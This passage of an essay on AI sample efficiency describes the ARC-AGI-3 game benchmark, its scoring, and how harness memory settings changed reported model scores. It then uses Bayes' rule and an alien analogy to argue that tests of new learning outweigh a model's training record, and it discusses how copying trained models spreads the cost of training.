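We can avoid arguing about an agent's past by giving it an unfamiliar task and measuring how much experience it needs to learn it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released such a test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things, so a player can rely only on basic assumptions, such as that objects persist and that some pursue goals. The games wait for each move and don't penalize thinking time, so a slow-clock alien should score as well as a human.

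The foundation tested its candidate games on 486 members of the public, ten per game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

For each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who finished that level:

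Level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50% was too generous for an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person. An agent that beats the baseline can get up to 115% for a level, but no game's total can exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An unfinished level earns nothing, and the final score is the average across all games.

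An agent that needed 100 times as many actions as a human would score 0.01% under this formula. In practice it would score zero, because the testers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human.

The foundation doesn't count scores on the 25 games it has made public. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. That program has learned nothing that would help it with a new game. The foundation also tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for this kind of game, because their scores would partly reflect the developers' intelligence.

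### From half a percent to nearly all

When the test came out, the best score by any leading model was 0.50%. Anyone who thought long training predicts slow learning could have cited this result, because models trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime were failing at games that some members of the public worked out in minutes.

Six months later, the evidence pointed the other way. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one version of the testing software and 99.9% with another. In a run with the second version, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize staff found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient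 even after models learned to finish the games.

The testing software, or harness, shows the model each screen, carries out the move it chooses, and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of recent moves and some brief notes.

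OpenAI ran the public games again, this time keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the explanation is easy to believe, because a person who forgot every plan after making one move would play badly too. OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

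Astra's two scores differ for much the same reason. The harness that gave 62.7%, called Standard, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The one that gave 99.9%, called Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records using OpenAI's own methods. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with Standard at maximum effort. How the harness handled memory therefore mattered more than the extra reasoning. TNW also corrects its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses.

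The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Provider Adapter seems closer to equal treatment when comparing a model with people, because the human testers kept their memories. If an alien kept only its written notes from each cello lesson and forgot the rest, one that was slow only in its original training would look like one that learns everything slowly.

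The format of the games may matter as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model whose preview version scored 0.40% on the official test in March, cleared every level of all five. The paper also found no sign that people needed fewer steps than the model. The copies were inexact because some of the puzzles depend on space, and the official score came from harder games that the foundation keeps private. Still, the result suggests that some of the early failures had more to do with reading the grids than with learning the rules.

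ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short. Astra's result is strong evidence that an agent that needed a huge amount of training can then learn small new things from as little experience as a person needs, or less. It is much weaker evidence about skills that take a person months to learn, which are the ones Patel has in mind.

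### Testing the alien

The employer can settle the matter more directly by teaching the alien something that takes a person weeks to learn. Suppose the employer is 80% sure at first that the alien is slow-always, perhaps after hearing about Sutskever's two students. The alien then masters bookbinding in 12 lessons, about as many as a person typically needs.

A slow-always alien would normally need about 1,200 lessons, but it might finish in 12 if it already knew something very similar. Say that the chance of this is 2%. A slow-once alien has a much better chance of finishing in 12, say 70%, since even people sometimes need a few more. These figures are invented, but the method, Bayes' rule, works with any others. Out of 1,000 aliens like this one, 800 would be slow-always, and 16 of those would finish in 12 lessons. The other 200 would be slow-once, and 140 of those would finish. That makes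 156 successful aliens, of which 16 are slow-always:

0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.016 / 0.156 ≈ 10%

Finishing the course within 12 lessons cut the probability that the alien is slow-always from 80% to about 10%. If the alien had not finished by then, the probability would have risen to about 93%.

Employers who read the training record differently would start from different figures, but successful tests soon bring them together:

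| Probability of slow-always, judging by the training record | After one new skill in 12 lessons | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 74% | 7.5% | 0.2% |

Each success multiplies the odds in favour of slow-once by 35, because success has a 70% chance under slow-once and a 2% chance under the alternative. The training record affects only the starting odds, so it adds almost nothing after two or three tests. Similarly, an insurer would care less about someone's old accidents after watching them drive for a year.

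The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the alien learned bookbinding quickly because it already knew how to make boxes, it might learn picture framing quickly for the same reason, and the second success would add little evidence. The employer should choose skills that have nothing in common and that take people about as long to learn as the ones the job requires. A hospital that wants to know whether the alien could become a surgeon may have no practical test, because the only convincing one takes a person ten years, so the training record would still be useful there.

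A record of how much experience the alien needed for each subject would be more useful than the total. An alien could use 100 times a human's experience by learning everything at a hundredth of the human rate, or by spending nearly all of it on talking and counting and then learning algebra and contract law in an ordinary number of lessons. The total is the same in both cases, but a record would show how quickly the alien learned its last few subjects, which are in effect tests of new learning.

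### One training for many minds

A species that learns slowly may still need little training time per adult if its trained adults can be copied. If each newborn alien has to go through its own 2,000 years of training, a society that wants 100 adults needs 200,000 years of childhood. If it can train one alien and make 99 exact copies of the adult, it needs 2,000 years, or 20 for each adult, the same as for humans. With a million copies, each adult's share is about 18 hours.

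Language models are already in this position. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that models could replace many workers quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as a human. Once a developer has trained a model, running another copy costs only the computing power, which may be far less than a salary.

Copies might also share what they learn later. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel imagines copies of one model doing different jobs across the economy and combining their knowledge. People can't combine knowledge this way because they can't merge their minds. If 100 copies of the slow-always alien could pool their experience perfectly, they would all learn to drive after only 30 hours of practice each.

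Pooling would not help with things that only one copy needs to know. If a person takes ten days to learn the habits of a new office, a slow-always copy takes 1,000, and 99 copies in other offices can't learn them for it. The post's author makes a similar exception for human workers. They could keep their advantage in jobs that change faster than developers can retrain a model, provided that automating the work would cost more than the wages it saves.
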